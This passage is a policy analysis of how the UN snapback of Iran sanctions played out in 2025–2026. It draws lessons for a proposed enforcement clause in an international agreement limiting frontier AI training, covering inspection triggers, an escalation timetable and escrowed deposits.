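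The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out the two main legal arguments made by Russia, China and Iran. They said that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and so could not invoke it, and that the earlier steps had never been properly completed. The Europeans had opened the dispute process in January 2020, but Russia maintained that the joint commission had never agreed to activate it.

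The second argument is stronger because, under the annexed deal, the complaining state is supposed to describe its efforts to exhaust the dispute process. But the operative paragraph of the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been a serious breach. Snapback would also have been pointless if states friendly to Iran could block it by refusing to agree that it had begun.

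### What came back

The six resolutions freeze certain Iranian assets, ban arms sales and restrict work on missiles and enrichment. They do not ban Iran's oil exports. The US representative described them as "narrowly scoped". The EU also restored its own, wider sanctions, including its ban on Iranian oil, but it was buying very little of it by then. The US had sanctioned Iran heavily since 2018, and war followed in February 2026, so nobody can isolate the added effect of the UN measures.

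Enforcement of the restored sanctions soon ran into the kind of opposition that snapback was designed to avoid. The snapback revived the Security Council's committee on Iran sanctions, but all the permanent members must agree on its chair. By August 2026 the dispute had left every one of the Council's subsidiary bodies, including those overseeing sanctions unrelated to Iran, without an agreed chair for eight months, the longest delay in its history, according to Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told the paper that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the snapback.

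Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing the matter, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. They lost votes on the agenda in March, June and July, each time by 11 to 2 with two abstentions (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2026). In September the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, while the sanctions committee was still paralysed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

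A panel of experts was supposed to investigate violations of the UN sanctions on Iran, but the Security Council never approved the members the secretary-general proposed. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)). The mandate was due to end nine days later, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France suggested it would look for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One option is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea.

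By late 2026, most Council members considered the sanctions to be in force, but two of the countries most important to Iran's trade denied that they existed. The reversed veto had restored the legal obligation and the committee on schedule, but appointing a chair and experts still required new agreement.

### A clause for an AI agreement

An AI clause could keep the rule that sanctions return unless a vote stops them, and fix the parts of snapback that failed. Under Resolution 2231, a permanent member could bring the sanctions back if it believed Iran had broken the deal. If the US and China had that power over each other, each would fear sanctions even if it complied, so each would have less reason to comply. The trigger should be something inspectors can establish: unmonitored chips above the permitted number, a training run above the cap, or a refusal to open a site within 24 hours. If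 refusal counts as a breach, nobody has to prove what is inside the building, and a government acting on secret intelligence only has to give inspectors the address.

The table gives one possible timetable. Each step from day 10 goes ahead unless three-quarters of the parties vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

| Day | What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|
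| 0 | A party names a suspected site | Suppliers hold new AI chips bound for the accused state |
| 1 | The 24 hours for opening the site run out | If it is still closed, foreign data centres stop renting computing power to its operator |
| 10 | Inspectors confirm a breach or still cannot enter | Ban on AI chips, chipmaking tools and servicing, and asset freezes on the operator and its suppliers |
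| 30 | A second team confirms the breach, or the site is still closed | The accused state loses a third of its deposit, and foreign banks stop serving the operator |
| 90 | Inspectors have not certified that the breach is over | It loses the rest, and other parties may add sanctions or suspend their own obligations |

A timetable like this could not stop a run that ends in three days. A violator might finish the run, let inspectors in on day 4 and promise not to do it again. A confirmed run above the cap should therefore cost the violator a third of its deposit, even if it then cooperates fully.

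A third party would hold the deposit in escrow and pay it out only on agreed conditions. The owner could not move the money in response to a clear threat, as Russia could have done with its reserves. There is a precedent in the 1981 settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran, which put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims that a tribunal upheld. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It did so for years but stopped in the 1990s, so the initial deposit is far more dependable than a promise to refill it.

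If each party deposited 0.5% of its yearly output, the US would pay in roughly $150 billion and China about $100 billion. A state should not deposit its own bonds, on which it could default, or assets in a currency it controls. The deposit should not be in a rival's currency either, since China, for example, would not want to keep dollars at a New York bank. Gold or a mix of other members' bonds, held in a country such as Switzerland, would suit both better. Forfeited money could compensate parties that suffer retaliation, but it should not go to the accuser, who would then profit from making accusations.

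A deposit deters more than its size suggests because a violator loses it quickly. In the deterrence model's worked example, sanctions costing 10 a year for five years had an expected cost of 17.7. A deposit of about 23 would deter as much if forfeiture after detection were 95% certain and followed within weeks. The violating state would also lose the deposit before a new AI system had much time to make the state stronger. Even so, a state that expected enormous wealth from superintelligence might see the deposit as a small fee.

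Each party would have to pass the necessary laws before the agreement took effect. In the EU, all the member governments would approve the measures once, at the start, so that no single government could block them during a crisis. In the US, the law would have to require sanctions when the inspectors gave notice of a violation, and leave the president no general power to waive them. Presidents usually insist on such a power, and Congress could restore it later, as it did with the sanctions on India. Passing the laws in advance makes sanctions faster and backing out more public, but a future legislature could still change those laws.

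Relief should depend on facts that inspectors can certify, such as an open site and a complete count of its chips. On the related question of when an agreement should raise its limits for everyone, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds a tension between conditions that are easy to verify and conditions that capture the real danger. For sanctions relief, the verifiable condition is usually better, because a vague one can lead to a dispute like the one between Iran and France in September 2025. The chip ban would end within a week of certification but return at once if inspectors found another breach in the following year.

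The inspectorate, the sanctions office and its budget should have no expiry date. If the members could not agree on a new head, the deputy would take over.

### The clause under strain

In a false alarm, a government might report that a neighbour is training a forbidden model at a site that turns out to be a weather-forecasting centre. If the centre admits inspectors within a day and they clear it within the week, the neighbour would lose a few days of chip deliveries. If the building also holds military secrets, the neighbour could cover unrelated equipment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

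A mistaken finding would be more serious. If parties made 40 unfounded complaints a year and inspectors wrongly confirmed 1% of them, an innocent state would face a chip ban about once every two and a half years. The second team is there to catch such errors before any money is paid, but both teams could make the same mistake if they relied on the same faulty method. A state could still use complaints to disrupt a rival's chip supply, so the agreement would need to limit the number of complaints and charge for baseless ones.

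If the US, a leading member, trained a model far above the cap and turned inspectors away, it could block any collective verdict under the draft by Scher and colleagues. With sanctions agreed in advance, turning inspectors away would be enough to trigger them, and by day 10 Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch law would all require companies to stop supplying American AI firms. Acting together under existing laws is easier for allies than being the first to volunteer. But the US could threaten each of them with tariffs or the loss of its protection, and a frightened parliament can repeal a law in days, so some of the ban would probably collapse.

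The timetable also creates a difficulty with China, which would have to keep to the cap for 90 days while the US trains whatever it likes. Few Chinese leaders would wait that long. But if the clause let China respond on day 10, one breach could end the agreement within two weeks. A period of about 30 days may be the most that a rival would accept.

Finke expects that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The clause would at least add to that reputational pressure, since other governments could point to a finding from a procedure that the US had accepted. Finke also describes a stronger alternative, in which the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt it. This would be faster than any sanction, but it would also let a rival shut down a country's AI industry over an unrelated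 quarrel, so governments might find it even harder to accept.

A trading hub that belongs to the agreement might refuse to comply and keep re-exporting chips to a sanctioned state, arguing that the finding of a violation was invalid. If the clause treats this refusal as a separate breach, the hub faces the same timetable, and suppliers can cut it off with little harm to themselves. This would not work against Taiwan, because the other members would be cutting off their own chip supply. It would also fail to contain China if China declared the whole procedure void and sold Huawei's chips to the violator. Permanent institutions would keep working in that case, unlike the UN committee on Iran, but only for the countries that still recognised them.

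The violator itself might hold out past day 90 or announce that it is leaving. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. All the steps in the timetable would fit within that period, provided the notice did not pause the timetable and the deposit stayed in escrow until every open case was closed. After that, the chip ban could continue against the former member, as against any other outsider.
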